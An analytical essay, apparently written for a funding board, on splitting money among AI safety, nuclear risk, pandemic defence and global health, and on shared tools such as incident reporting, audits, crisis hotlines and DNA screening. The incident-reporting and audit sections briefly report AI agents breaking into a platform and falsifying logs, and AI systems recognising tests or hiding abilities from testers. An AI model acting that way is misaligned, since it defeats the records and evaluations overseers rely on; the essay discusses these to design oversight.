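If advanced AI is near, work becomes more valuable when it removes a danger AI is about to increase, or settles something before AI makes it hard to change. Examples include checks on biological materials, laws against cruel farming methods that AI would make profitable, and detailed plans for making AI safer with existing techniques. The nuclear hotline also becomes more valuable if it can be working within two years, because the danger of war may be highest just before the transition. If negotiations would take ten years, it loses much of its value.

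A slow project can still be worth funding, because advanced AI may come late. On the invented dates used earlier, the vaccine keeps between a fifth and a third of its value. The board should therefore choose the vaccine over nets only if it would do more than three to five times as much good for the same money in a world without advanced AI.

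## Where does extra money or effort achieve most?

A project's value also depends on what other funders already pay for. If governments had already bought every useful crisis hotline, another $25 million for hotlines would achieve very little, however terrible a nuclear war would be. The board needs to estimate the marginal return, the good done by the next dollar, which can be higher for a modest problem than for an enormous one.

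### Importance, tractability and neglectedness

People in effective altruism usually estimate a marginal return by asking how important, tractable and neglected a problem is. This can look like a checklist, but *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* defines the three terms so that they multiply together:

importance = good done / % of the problem solved

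tractability = % of the problem solved / % increase in resources

neglectedness = % increase in resources / extra dollar

Everything cancels except the good done per extra dollar. Replacing dollars with researcher-hours gives the return on effort.

Suppose that solving a problem completely would save a million lives, and that increasing the field's resources by 1% solves 0.01% of the problem. If others spend $20 million, an extra $1 million is a 5% increase, which solves 0.05% of the problem and saves 500 lives. If others spend $300 million, the same $1 million is an increase of only a third of a percent and saves about 33 lives, even though the problem is just as important.

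### Splitting $100 million

Now suppose the board considers only AI safety and nuclear risk. It judges AI safety three times as important and thinks the two are equally tractable. Others already spend $300 million on AI safety and $20 million on nuclear risk, and the board has $100 million to add.

The answer depends on how quickly returns fall as a field grows. A common assumption is that they are logarithmic, which means that every doubling of a field's budget does the same amount of good. Going from $20 million to $40 million then achieves as much as going from $40 million to $80 million. The marginal return is:

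importance / total spending

The first dollar has a value of 3/300, or 0.01, in AI safety and 1/20, or 0.05, in nuclear risk, so it does five times as much good in nuclear risk, even though AI is the more important problem. That advantage shrinks as the nuclear budget grows and disappears when AI safety has three times as much money as nuclear risk. The two fields will have $420 million between them, so the best totals are $315 million for AI safety and $105 million for nuclear risk. To reach those totals, the board should give $15 million to AI safety and $85 million to nuclear risk.

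| To AI safety | To nuclear risk | Good done, as a share of the best possible |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $0 | 48% |
| $75 million | $25 million | 82% |
| $50 million | $50 million | 95% |
| $15 million | $85 million | 100% |
| $0 | $100 million | 99% |

Giving everything to the more important problem loses more than half of the potential benefit. A slightly wrong split loses very little, and an equal split loses only 5%.

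The ratio of three to one is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. If importance followed the forecasting tournament's ratio of about 5 to 1 for extinction risk, each field should get $50 million. With Ord's ratio of 100 to 1, AI safety should get all the money.

The result also changes if returns fall more slowly. Suppose the good done grows with the square root of spending, so that four times the money does twice the good. AI safety should then have nine times as much money as nuclear risk, or $378 million compared with $42 million. To reach those totals, the board would give $78 million to AI safety and $22 million to nuclear risk, almost the reverse of the first answer. If returns never fell, AI safety would get the whole $100 million.

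A field may also be unable to use all the money it is offered. If nuclear groups could hire only enough people to spend $30 million more this year, the board could give the other $70 million to AI safety. But at those totals, an extra dollar would still achieve two and a half times as much in nuclear work as in AI safety, if nuclear groups could use it. The board might do better to train nuclear specialists or hold some money until next year, unless it expects advanced AI so soon that next year's grants would come too late.

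Feng objects that most real returns follow an S-shaped curve. Early work is inefficient, but as people learn what works, each dollar achieves more than the last, and returns fall only later. Solar power followed this pattern. On such a curve, a neglected field may be a poor place for a small grant, because the money runs out before the work becomes efficient. There are signs of this in nuclear work. Toma (2022) argues in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* that large multi-year commitments give groups a freedom to try new approaches that small, restricted grants do not.

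*ITN framework* describes one response to the problem, in which the philosophers Will MacAskill and Teruji Thomas and their colleague Aron Vallinder replace neglectedness with "leverage", the effect of existing work on the value of further work. This effect can be positive or negative. Leverage is more accurate, but to use it the board needs to know where on the curve a field is. Neglectedness is popular partly because a board can look it up in a budget.

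### What others already spend

Actual budgets are hard to compare because the available totals count very different things. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists what AI safety funders gave in 2025 and expect to give in 2026. For nuclear work, the forecasting question *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues* gives yearly totals up to 2021 from a grants database, the Peace and Security Funding Map. *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* classifies grants from one fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, some of which go to biosecurity. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports how much Coefficient Giving is allocating to GiveWell's recommended charities.

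| Field and year | Total | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety, 2025 | About $570 million | Philanthropic funders on Manifund's list; some money appears twice |
| AI safety, 2026 | About $1.85 billion | The same list's expected giving, including some money for other causes |
| Nuclear risk, 2021 | $27 million | Philanthropic grants only |
| Pandemic defence, 2025 | About $2.4 million | The Survival and Flourishing Fund only |
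| Global health, 2026 | $1 billion | Coefficient Giving's grants to GiveWell's charities only |
| Foreign aid, 2024 | Over $35 billion | Everything managed by USAID, including much that is not health |

The 2026 figure for AI safety is probably too high. More than half of it is $1 billion that Coefficient has allocated to all catastrophic risks, and some of that money may go to pandemic defence. The figure also includes $100 million from Macroscopic, a Swiss funder that uses some of this money to support animal welfare. But it leaves out government institutes and the safety teams that AI companies pay for themselves.

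AI safety had about 21 times as much philanthropic funding in 2025 as nuclear risk had in 2021. With logarithmic returns and equal tractability, an extra dollar would do more good in AI safety only if AI were more than 21 times as important as nuclear risk. But governments also pay for arms control. If a hypothetical $1 billion a year of public money did the same job as the philanthropic grants, the nuclear field would have almost twice as much money as AI safety had in 2025. The board therefore has to decide which public spending substitutes for its own, since a treaty inspectorate, for example, does not replace an independent group that criticises the treaty.

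Spending on pandemic defence is even harder to total, since hospitals and vaccine factories also do other work. Benjamin Todd, in *What would actually reduce AI risk*, considers work on engineered pandemics unusually tractable and much of it still neglected. He lists wastewater monitoring, better protective equipment, cleaner indoor air and faster vaccines.

Staff numbers are rough too. Todd compares the few thousand people working to reduce the risks from AI with more than 100,000 working to make it arrive sooner. On some questions, such as how to treat digital minds, he counts only tens of people worldwide. Funders have few staff. Manifund's estimates add up to about 140 full-time staff for $1.85 billion of expected grants, or about $13 million per staff member. Headcounts are less informative in pandemic defence and global health, where a doctor may spend one month a year on the problem.

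Global health is far less neglected than the other fields, yet some of its charities are still very cost-effective. The board doesn't need the three factors there, because GiveWell estimates the cost of saving a life directly. Aid cuts have raised the value of an extra dollar. The 18% fall in international HIV funding in 2025 would raise the marginal return by 22% if returns were logarithmic, and by more if the cuts closed especially good programmes. Coefficient's $1 billion for 2026 is nearly six times the $175 million it first announced, but it is less than 3% of what USAID managed in 2024, and TNW reports that Coefficient calls it a one-off surge.

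### Has funding for other existential risks fallen?

People who work on nuclear war, pandemics and other non-AI catastrophes often complain that AI has taken their money. Their clearest loss is the MacArthur Foundation's departure from nuclear security, though AI was not the stated reason for it. MacArthur had funded work on global security since 1984 and, by its own estimate, supplied about 45% of the philanthropic money for independent nuclear groups before announcing in early 2021 that it would leave. Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* reports that the programme was a time-limited "big bet" and that the decision followed a midpoint review. According to MacArthur's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone's Final Grantees*, the foundation paid out over $30 million in closing grants between 2020 and 2023.

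Toma estimated that the exit would leave a gap of about $5 million a year, after allowing for new funders. That is nearly a fifth of the 2021 total. One of those funders, Longview Philanthropy, has since helped launch a $10 million consortium to revive nuclear philanthropy, according to Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF*.

Nuclear funding had already dropped before MacArthur left. The Funding Map recorded $83.7 million in 2018 and $27.2 million in 2021, a fall of two-thirds. Starting from 2018 exaggerates the decline because that year was a peak, but funding in 2021 was still 41% lower than in 2016. Some of the recorded fall may also be due to grants that had not yet been added to the database.

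The evidence is mixed on whether funding for existential risks other than AI has fallen. In *Historical EA funding data*, Jacco examined the published grants of Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient, and found that AI funding had risen while funding for the other risks was about the same as over the previous five years or so. A commenter replied that this did not match what was happening to the best-known organisations. ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after disasters such as a nuclear winter, had cut back massively, and two research centres on global catastrophes had also shrunk. Other groups have moved almost entirely to AI. For example, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which spread its money more widely in earlier rounds, gave 86% of it to AI in 2025 and 7% to biosecurity.

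Both accounts could be accurate. Jacco's breakdown covers only one funder, which could have spent the same amount on pandemics while smaller organisations lost grants elsewhere. Open Philanthropy's database may also have been missing as much as half of its 2025 spending on catastrophic risks, and Jacco withdrew an earlier conclusion that effective altruism's funding was falling overall after readers supplied missing figures. There is good evidence of a sharp fall in nuclear philanthropy up to 2021 and in funding for particular organisations. The share of funding going to all non-AI risks combined has fallen because AI funding grew so much, but nobody has shown that the amount has fallen.

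### Is wealth from AI companies changing the totals?

AI wealth has begun to change the totals in 2026, though by much less than the headlines suggest. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that owns about a quarter of OpenAI, gave away about $7.6 million in 2024. Its target for 2026 is at least $1 billion, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). Manifund notes that this target counts approved agreements, and that the foundation had paid out nearly $200 million by late September. Much of the money is for health. For example, *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) announces more than $125 million from the foundation for scientific datasets.

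Manifund expects the OpenAI Foundation to give $250 million to AI safety in 2026, which would be about a fifth of the field's growth since 2025. Coefficient accounts for nearly half of the growth, and most of its money still comes from the Facebook fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna.

Anthropic's money could be much larger, but little of it has arrived. The company listed its shares on 19 November 2026. UA.News' *Anthropic’s IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity* estimates about $80 billion in a company fund, $23 billion in employee pledges and $53 billion in matching contributions. The company fund's first commitment was $200 million to study how AI affects workers. The seven founders have separately promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

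Many employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. The founders can also withdraw their promises, and the shares had fallen below the offer price within a week, as Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet* points out. The UA.News estimate of $80 billion for the company fund used a price of $95 a share. At the offer price of $83, the fund would be worth about $71 billion.

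Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimated in May that the charitable assets linked to OpenAI and Anthropic come to about $370 billion. If their owners gave away 10% a year, that would be $37 billion. A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* doubts they will give that much, because wealthy people in earlier booms tended to give only 1% or 1.5% a year. At those rates they would give between $3.7 billion and $5.6 billion a year to all causes, still two to three times what AI safety funders expect to give in 2026.

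Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, models how much of this money AI safety could use. In his main scenario, which he does not present as a forecast, the field has $6.84 billion available in 2028 but can responsibly spend only $0.92 billion, and its capacity does not catch up with the available money until 2033. The $0.92 billion figure looks low, since Manifund's list already puts expected spending in 2026 at twice that, though Chuzeville defines AI safety more narrowly.

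Small projects, at least, could use more money now. When the new programme grantmaking.ai gave away $1 million this year, reviewers endorsed 91 of the 581 applications, but the money covered only 33 projects.

If annual funding rose from $1.85 billion to $6.84 billion, logarithmic returns would cut the value of the next AI safety dollar by almost three-quarters. A board that expects the increase has a reason to fund AI safety early and keep more of its later money for fields the new donors neglect. It should also consider that the money may never come. TNW points out that money to scrutinise AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' share prices, so a crash could shrink the safety budget when it was most needed.

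The AI boom may also help pay for malaria nets. Manifund reports that when Coefficient invests in AI and biosecurity companies, it now donates its shares by default to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that it has no financial interest in the AI policies it funds. The charity says Coefficient expects these investments to reach hundreds of millions of dollars by the end of 2027, though nobody knows what the shares will be worth.

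### Why tractability is the weakest input

The board can look up budgets and compare forecasts of risk, but tractability is harder to estimate because the board has to know how much of a problem an extra grant would solve. Researchers have tested malaria nets in randomised trials, choosing by chance which communities got nets first and then comparing how many children died. Nobody can run such a trial to find out whether hotlines between nuclear powers prevent wars.

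AI funders cannot count the catastrophes they prevent. Campos and Schiff explain in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that these funders therefore rely on indirect signs of success, and that they choose these signs based on what they already believe about AI. By contrast, people who work on the environment can measure water quality or carbon emissions, whatever their strategy.

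Funders may not know whether a grant helped or did harm. Campos and Schiff describe the dispute over Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI. Critics say the grant helped OpenAI speed up AI and so made the world more dangerous. Defenders reply that OpenAI would have found the money elsewhere, and that the grant gave a funder who cared about safety some influence over the company. Lightcone Infrastructure, an organisation that supports AI safety work, closed one of its main programmes because it could not tell whether the effect had been good or bad.

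In the $100 million example, an error about tractability matters more than one about budgets. If nuclear work were only a seventh as tractable as AI work, the board should give AI safety the whole amount instead of $15 million. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range* allows for differences much larger than sevenfold, even among problems with a workable plan. According to *Importance, Neglectedness, Tractability (Effective Altruism Definitions Sequence)*, very few people try to solve the equation, because they usually cannot put exact numbers on tractability.

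Neglect might itself be a sign of low tractability. After MacArthur's announcement, some people argued that it had left nuclear policy because decades of grants had achieved too little. If so, other donors should hesitate to replace it. *Here’s the funding gap that gets me the most emotionally worked up* also says it is unclear how tractable nuclear policy is, but still favors having a flourishing field. It favors small donors giving $3 million or more a year to the best projects that MacArthur abandoned, though it is unsure whether this would do more good than funding AI safety or biosecurity.

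Funders lack measured outcomes, so they have tried several substitutes. One is to check whether grants met their goals. Evaluators of the MacArthur Foundation's final nuclear grants used a four-point scale to rate progress towards goals set by the foundation's nuclear team. They found, for example, that many important organisations had improved their finances. This shows that the grants strengthened the field, but not that war became less likely.

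Counting activities is simpler than measuring their effects. Halcyon Futures, which helps start AI safety and biosecurity organisations, reports 30 new organisations and companies, $500 million in further funding and 200 career changes. Someone who thinks the AI safety community has helped speed up AI could accept all those numbers and still consider Halcyon's work harmful.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund relies on a panel of part-time evaluators. In 2026 it expected its Freedom track, one of three grant tracks, to distribute $2–4 million, but the recommendations came to $31 million. New donors and new applications may explain some of the difference, but such a large gap suggests that even the organisers could not predict what their evaluators would consider worth funding.

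Other funders pay for results after they appear. The Survival and Flourishing Fund is offering a prize of $5–20 million for getting leading AI companies to start inspecting each other for security risks before releasing a model. A judge can verify that an inspection took place and read its findings. The judge would still have to guess how much harm it prevented, but not whether the applicants could do the work.

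Some pandemic defences can be tested now because they also work against ordinary illness. Todd expects cleaner air and better protective equipment to reduce common respiratory infections as well as the worst pandemics. The pandemic-defence applicant could therefore install air filters in half of a city's schools, chosen at random, and compare how many children catch colds in schools with and without them. An engineered virus might spread differently, and the trial would not measure how likely an attack is. But it would give the board a measured effect for at least one step of the calculation, which neither the hotline group nor the AI institute can easily offer.

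## Can the same institutions and methods serve both?

The pandemic-defence applicant could test air filters in schools. The filters would slow the spread of a virus whether it came from an animal, a laboratory accident or an attacker helped by AI. This is dual-benefit work, which lowers both a present-day risk and a risk from advanced AI. If enough projects do that, the board can commit part of its $100 million without first deciding which risk matters more.

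### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

In 2015 Seth Baum, who studies global catastrophic risk, proposed reducing a wide range of long-term dangers through measures that also bring benefits soon. Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, applied the idea to the dispute within AI between those he called "presentists", who want attention to go to existing AI, and "futurists", who want it to go to AI that could transform the world. He thought the two sides had more in common with each other than with researchers who build AI for its intellectual interest and leave others to deal with the consequences.

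Baum identified three activities that both sides should support. One is persuading more AI researchers to care how their work affects society. He expects researchers who learn to worry about biased sentencing software to keep worrying when systems become far more capable. His evidence is that norms against slavery and racism have lasted, but that is weak evidence that a norm of caring about AI's social effects would survive in companies racing each other.

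Another activity is technical research that applies to AI of any strength. Baum's example is *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, and five colleagues. It discusses unintended harm from near-term systems, but Amodei told an interviewer that the same problems mattered for long-term AI. The last activity is policy. Officials who regulate today's AI gain expertise that they will need later, and a law written in general terms can still apply after the technology changes. Baum mentions the wording "choose the AI design that is more beneficial to society", which a court would struggle to enforce.

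He advised campaigners to lead with near-term issues, because officials and most AI researchers found them easier to take seriously. That was good advice in 2018 but is less reliable now. On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping told Donald Trump that their countries should cooperate to keep AI under human control, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA para manter a IA*.

*Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2019) describes how people focused on near-term and long-term concerns could learn from each other. Policies and collaborations set up now may shape how advanced AI turns out, so people who fear advanced AI should follow today's disputes. People working on privacy or bias could use the long-term side's forecasts and contingency plans. These are good reasons for each side to read the other's work, but weaker reasons to fund it.

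In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose basing joint action on an idea from constitutional law, the "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why. Such agreements helped produce the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Stix and Maas set two conditions for using one: nobody can settle the underlying disagreement in the time available, and the practical problem is urgent. They accept that both conditions are open to dispute, since someone who expects advanced AI around 2050, for example, may prefer to keep arguing.

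They suggest four areas for such agreements: how researchers publish work that others could misuse, military AI, disinformation, and protection from surveillance and manipulation. For example, a privacy campaigner and someone who fears a permanent dictatorship could both support the same limit on facial recognition. The campaigner wants to protect people the police are watching now, while the other wants to stop a future ruler from making opposition impossible.

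Their evidence that unity helps comes from three historical cases. Biologists met at Asilomar in 1975 and set shared safety standards for altering DNA. A coalition of natural and social scientists helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. By contrast, a public quarrel in 2003 between two leading figures in nanotechnology produced a caricature of the field and, they argue, led it to miss a chance to influence policy. These cases make the claim plausible, but three chosen examples can't show how often divided experts succeed or united ones fail.

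Stix and Maas also describe how these agreements go wrong. An agreement can break down when AI changes, because nobody has examined where the common ground ends. It can also cut short a discussion that would have led everyone to a better policy. The worst result is an agreement on words alone, such as "AI developers should be responsible", which commits nobody to anything. A certification scheme with named safety tests would give each side something it can check.

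### How present AI could worsen other disasters

These three works mainly concern disputes among people who already work on AI. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) also discusses nuclear war and pandemics. A risk factor, as the paper uses the term, may not destroy humanity's prospects by itself, but it makes a disaster that would do so more likely or makes people less able to respond. War between great powers is the standard example.

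Some researchers argue that existing AI could worsen disasters indirectly, as well as by raising tension between nuclear states and helping people design pathogens. Competition over AI can divert money and attention from other dangers. Recommendation systems that spread false claims about vaccines can weaken the response to a pandemic, and AI surveillance could help a repressive government stay in power indefinitely. Developers in a race can also be tempted to skip safety work, and they may still be skipping it when they build much more powerful systems.

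In their diagram, AI's effect on relations between states influences five of the six sources of existential risk they consider, while surveillance influences one. They tentatively suggest that relations between states deserve more research for that reason, but call the comparison speculative. They are right to be cautious, because a factor that affects more risks doesn't necessarily add more risk in total. Raising five separate 1% risks by a twentieth each adds 0.25 percentage points, while raising a single 10% risk by a tenth adds a full point. They also leave out most of AI's benefits, such as faster vaccine design, so their diagram cannot show whether present AI makes the world more dangerous on balance.

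Even so, the routes they describe give the nuclear applicant a reason to care about AI policy now, and the AI institute a reason to care about diplomacy. They give the malaria charity much less reason to care about AI policy. Disinformation about vaccines could hurt its work, but few measures that reduce AI risk will help supply bed nets.

### When a shared project is worth funding

A project that serves two goals usually serves each less well than a specialised one would. Suppose a $10 million project makes 10 units of progress on either nuclear risk or AI risk if it specialises, and 6 units on each if it serves both. The shared project makes 12 units of progress in total, but whether a funder should choose it depends on how they weigh the two goals.

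A funder that gives AI a weight of w, and nuclear risk the remaining 1 − w, values the three options as follows:

specialised AI project = 10 × w

specialised nuclear project = 10 × (1 − w)

shared project = 6 × w + 6 × (1 − w) = 6

The shared project is best only if neither goal has a weight of 60% or more. With weights of 55% and 45%, the better specialised project is worth 5.5 and the shared one 6. With weights of 70% and 30%, the better specialised project is worth 7. A board that strongly favours one danger should therefore not expect dual-benefit work to be the best option.

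An agreement between funders changes this. Take two funders with $10 million each, one that cares only about nuclear risk and one that cares only about AI:

| What they fund | Progress on nuclear risk | Progress on AI risk |
|---|---|---|
| Each funds its own specialised project | 10 | 10 |
| Both fund shared projects | 12 | 12 |
| Nuclear funder specialises, AI funder shares | 16 | 6 |
| AI funder specialises, nuclear funder shares | 6 | 16 |

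Both funders gain 2 units by agreeing, even though neither cares about the other's goal. But they face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by breaking the agreement whatever the other does, and both end up worse off if both break it than if both keep it. They could avoid this by paying into a joint account that releases money only when both have contributed.

The funders could also rely on their wish to work together again. If cheating ends the arrangement, the cheater gains 4 units once and loses 2 in each later year that the arrangement would have lasted. Cheating is a net loss if the arrangement would otherwise be likely to continue for more than two years after that. So a funder who expects the AI transition within two years is a less dependable partner.

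The budgets also need to be fairly equal for full pooling to benefit both sides. At the same rates, the $570 million that philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2025 would produce 570 units of AI progress if it all went to specialised work. If they pooled it with the $27 million recorded for nuclear risk in 2021 and spent everything on shared projects, they would get only about 358. But the AI funders could put just $27 million into shared projects, matching the nuclear funders, and spend the rest on specialised work. Each side would then get 5.4 more units than from specialised work alone, a gain of 20% for the nuclear funders and about 1% for the AI funders.

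This assumes that the second benefit is real. Applicants have a reason to claim one, since it doubles the number of funders they can approach. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a project really gives 6 units to one goal and 4 to the other. Funding it jointly produces 12 and 8, and the second funder would have done better alone. In general, for two equal funders with opposite goals to both gain from a shared project, it has to be more than half as good for each as the best specialised one.

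### Reporting incidents

Pandemic defence has the most developed rules for reporting incidents. Under the International Health Regulations, a government that detects an unusual outbreak asks whether its effects are serious, whether it is unexpected, whether it could spread abroad and whether it could lead to travel or trade restrictions. If at least two of these are true, the government must notify the World Health Organization within 24 hours. States adopted a similar treaty for nuclear accidents in 1986, after Chernobyl.

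The European Union's AI Act uses incident reporting for both present harms and advanced AI. Its definition of a serious incident includes a death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure and a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. A discriminatory hiring system and an AI agent that shuts down a power grid could both qualify. However, the Act sets separate duties for high-risk uses such as recruitment and for the most capable general-purpose models.

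American states have taken a narrower approach. California's 2025 law on frontier AI, meaning the most capable models, focuses on catastrophes that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage. Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which also handles earthquakes and wildfires. New York has passed a similar law. Illinois has now passed an Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires large AI companies to set safety standards and disclose more about them, according to NBC 5 Chicago's *New Illinois law aims to prevent AI catastrophes before they happen*. These laws would do little about harms to individuals, such as a parole algorithm misjudging a prisoner.

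An AI incident can be harder for outsiders to detect than a disease outbreak. Sick people go to hospital whether or not their government wants the world to know, and foreign doctors can spot the disease in travellers. An AI company may be the only organisation that knows what its system did, and the system may also interfere with the evidence, which a virus cannot do. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face this year and tried to hide it by falsifying logs. A reporting rule for advanced AI therefore needs records that the AI cannot alter.

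### Audits and early warning

Independent auditors can check whether a laboratory's safety cabinets work or whether a hospital has the masks listed in its records. They can compare the parole algorithm's predictions with what released prisoners did, and see whether its mistakes affect one racial group more than others. But auditors of advanced AI want to know about failures that nobody has seen. If a system passes all 1,000 tests, they can be 95% confident only that its failure rate is below about 0.3%, so a system that handles a million tasks a day could still fail about 3,000 times a day.

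Even that limit holds only if the system behaves in tests as it does in use. A capable AI system might recognise a test and change its behaviour, which a parole algorithm can't do. All these audits still need some of the same conditions, such as a legal right of access, an auditor whose income does not depend on the result, and permission to publish. Without that permission, a developer can redact the auditor's report, as Anthropic did with METR's. A law that guaranteed these conditions could help people who study bias as well as those who study loss of control.

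How much time an early warning gives depends on the danger. Monitoring wastewater might give a city days or weeks before its hospitals fill. Radar and satellites give a government minutes before a missile lands. For present AI harms, a rise in complaints can reveal a new kind of fraud. For advanced AI, the usual method is to test a model for dangerous abilities before its release, but testers may fail to bring out an ability the model has.

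All these systems also produce false alarms. Suppose one event in 100 is dangerous, and a detector catches 90% of the dangerous events but also flags 5% of the harmless ones. Only about 15% of its alarms will be real. With wastewater, officials can take another sample. With missiles they may not have time, and an AI company that stops a training run for every alarm may soon start ignoring alarms. Statistical methods for setting thresholds carry over well between fields, but each field needs its own threshold because the harm from a missed attack or a needless pause varies greatly from one field to another.

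*What Makes Catastrophic Incidents Different?* (Roberts, 2026) identifies eight factors that can help emergency managers recognise early when an ordinary disaster is becoming a catastrophe, and offers questions to use in planning and during an incident. The advice is not specific to one cause, so it could help in a pandemic or after an AI-driven attack on the electricity supply, but only once something has begun to go wrong.

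### Liability and emergency exercises

Liability, the duty to pay for harm one causes, works best when the victim can identify who caused the harm and that party has enough money to pay. Many present AI harms fit this description. Somebody who loses a job because of a faulty screening tool can sue, and the threat of lawsuits gives companies a reason to test their products. Governments also use liability for nuclear power stations, though usually with insurance requirements and special limits on what the operator must pay. Liability is no use against nuclear war, because the courts may not survive it.

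Liability gives an advanced AI company too little incentive to be careful when the possible damage exceeds what the company is worth. If a company worth $500 billion takes a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage, the average damage is $100 billion. But the company can lose at most everything it has, so its own average loss is only $5 billion, and it has a twentieth of the incentive it should have. Compulsory insurance or heavy penalties for near misses would narrow the gap, for AI and for other dangerous technologies. These measures would achieve nothing after an extinction, so liability would have to work through smaller accidents that come first.

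Exercises for different dangers have much in common, even when their scenarios differ. In a pandemic, a nuclear attack or an AI-driven cyberattack, hospitals need backup power, officials need to know who is in charge, and people need food and reliable information. Roberts also suggests training for the effects of catastrophic incidents. If one exercise can rehearse the loss of a regional power grid for all three dangers, the foundation doesn't need to fund a separate one for each.

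Most emergency exercises assume that responders can trust their own computers. In an emergency involving advanced AI, the software that schedules ambulances or summarises reports might be compromised. An exercise designed for floods would not test whether a hospital can work without that software. Military exercises can instead be too realistic, and a rival may mistake them for preparation to attack. An exercise for an AI conflict between states would therefore need advance notice, as large military exercises do.

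### Crisis hotlines

Washington and Moscow agreed to set up their first hotline in 1963, after slow communication had made the Cuban missile crisis more dangerous. American and Chinese officials discussed a similar hotline for AI in 2023 and met in Switzerland the following year, but the Chinese delegates dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026). In November 2024 the two countries did agree to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Alarm over Mythos, an Anthropic model with powerful hacking abilities, revived the idea of an emergency channel in spring 2026.

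The two governments agreed that September to create one and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, which *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) also reports. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which the White House refers to "SI incidents", using Trump's preferred term, superintelligence, while China's State Council refers to "AI incidents". The two governments will find it harder to agree on which events count as incidents than on a name for them.

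Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to computers in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that closes a hospital. Chan's threshold would exclude many break-ins that did no lasting damage, while Triolo's could produce so many messages that nobody read them carefully. The four questions for disease outbreaks are one model, because they cover severity, surprise and the chance of spread.

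Triolo also thinks that each government must first require its own AI companies to report serious incidents. The nuclear analogy is weakest here, because a president knows whether he has ordered a missile launch but may not know that a private company's AI agent has entered a foreign hospital's network. Without domestic reporting, the people at both ends of a hotline would know only what they had read in the news.

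The channel could still be very useful for preventing nuclear war. If an AI agent accidentally disrupted a military network, a quick explanation might persuade the other side that it was not the start of an attack. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, says that an incident affecting nuclear command should reach both leaders quickly. The foundation's nuclear applicant could cover such incidents in its project by adding AI specialists to the staff who run and test crisis communications. That would probably cost far less than creating a second organisation.

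In November the channel was still mostly a promise. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that on the 10th US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover how to test advanced models before their release. On the 19th, during the summit in Shenzhen, Veja reported that officials still had to settle the channel's details. After the summit, Bessent said Trump and Xi had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026). This goes beyond the earlier commitment on nuclear command, but his reported remarks gave no threshold or opening date for the channel.

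Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, suspects that September's limited results were already close to the most that relations between the two countries allow. Trump also told the Shenzhen meeting that the United States opposes "globalist" regulation of AI. A hotline may survive when a treaty would not, because it does not require either side to slow down, reveal its models or trust the other's intentions. For the same reason, it can help contain an accident but does little to make one less likely.

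### Inspection and DNA orders

The International Atomic Energy Agency can count fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. It treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one weapon, and its inspectors can weigh what a country declares, seal it and check later whether any is missing. This method does not work for software, because somebody can copy a trained AI model onto another computer without removing the original. An inspector who finds one copy cannot tell from it how many others exist.

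Inspectors could count the hardware instead. Training a leading model takes a huge number of specialised chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. But counting the chips inside a country misses the ones it rents elsewhere. AsiaOne reports that this is why the US Commerce Department moved in November to restrict China's use of advanced chips in overseas data centres. Chip counts are also a better guide to who can train a new model than to who can run a stolen one, because running a model takes much less hardware.

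AI is more like a pathogen than a nuclear weapon here, since both can copy themselves. States have never agreed on an inspectorate for the Biological Weapons Convention. Its annual budget is $1.4 million, which is less than it takes to run a McDonald's restaurant, according to a comparison by Toby Ord that Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen cite. Anyone who wants inspections for AI should therefore study why governments accepted them for uranium but not for pathogens.

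Biology does have a checkpoint, because companies that make DNA to order can compare each sequence with known dangerous pathogens and check who the customer is. Screening works the same whether the customer learned what to order from a textbook or from an AI system, and it could also hinder an AI that tried to order the DNA itself. One screening project may therefore serve people worried about engineered pandemics and people worried about AI misuse almost as well as two specialised projects. It would comfortably pass the test of being more than half as good for each.

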